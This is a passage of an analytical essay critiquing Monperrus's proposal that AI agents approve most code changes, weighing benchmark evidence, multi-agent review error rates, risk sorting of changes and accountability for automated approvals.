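Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that models should give approvals too. People review code to find defects, enforce a common style, pass on knowledge and keep the team informed, and he thinks coding agents can now do each of these at lower cost. Developers in large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for a response.

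His other main argument is that people can't keep up with the amount of code AI writes, so they approve whatever looks correct and passes the tests. In his view, human approval then gives a false sense of safety and still slows work down. He would have an independent agent approve most changes, including small features, bug fixes, dependency updates and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and code that legally requires a responsible person.

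In one study, developers given no security instructions found 12% of the planted flaws, so a human approval is weak evidence that a change is secure. The company that doubled its output with AI let nearly a third of its changes through without human review.

But Monperrus's evidence is mostly about other tasks. He relies heavily on SWE-bench, in which a model fixes a problem that somebody has already described and existing tests check the result. A reviewer gets no description of the problem and usually has no test that reveals it. OpenAI, whose models competed on SWE-bench, said in February 2026 that the benchmark's main version no longer measured coding ability well. Monperrus also calls agent reviews deterministic, meaning the same change always gets the same answer, but PRGuard's changing verdicts contradict this.

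Monperrus proposes reducing missed flaws by requiring several independent agents to approve each change. If three reviewers each wrongly block 8% of sound changes and their mistakes are independent, together they would block about 22%. If each catches 78% of flaws and their misses are also independent, together they would catch 99%. The eight models in SecPRBench together caught only 91%, so a team would get most of the extra false alarms but less protection than expected.

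Sorting changes by risk is harder than his list suggests. The curl flaw that every model misdiagnosed came from a nine-line change. The FFmpeg bug became dangerous when a developer reorganised the code, and seven SecPRBench cases are failed bug fixes. All of these changes would probably have counted as routine. It would be better to sort changes by what the changed code can reach, though that is often what the reviewer has to find out.

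Kamalı and colleagues propose nearly the opposite arrangement. Agents would prepare the change, gather context and suggest comments, and people would make the decisions at each stage. They cite research in which reviewers with AI help reported a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones. If the same is true for security, keeping a person in charge won't achieve much unless that person has time and instructions to look for vulnerabilities.

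Responsibility is a separate question from accuracy. Jani Nikula, who works on the kernel's graphics code, expects parts of that code to keep requiring at least two people to be involved in every change, even if developers also record LLM reviews. Monperrus admits that automatic approval leaves nobody accountable when a change causes harm, but thinks the arrangements for other automatic checks can cover it. That could work if a named person is responsible for the approval rule. Whoever decides that a model may approve a certain kind of change has in effect approved every change of that kind, and should get the reports when one turns out to be vulnerable.
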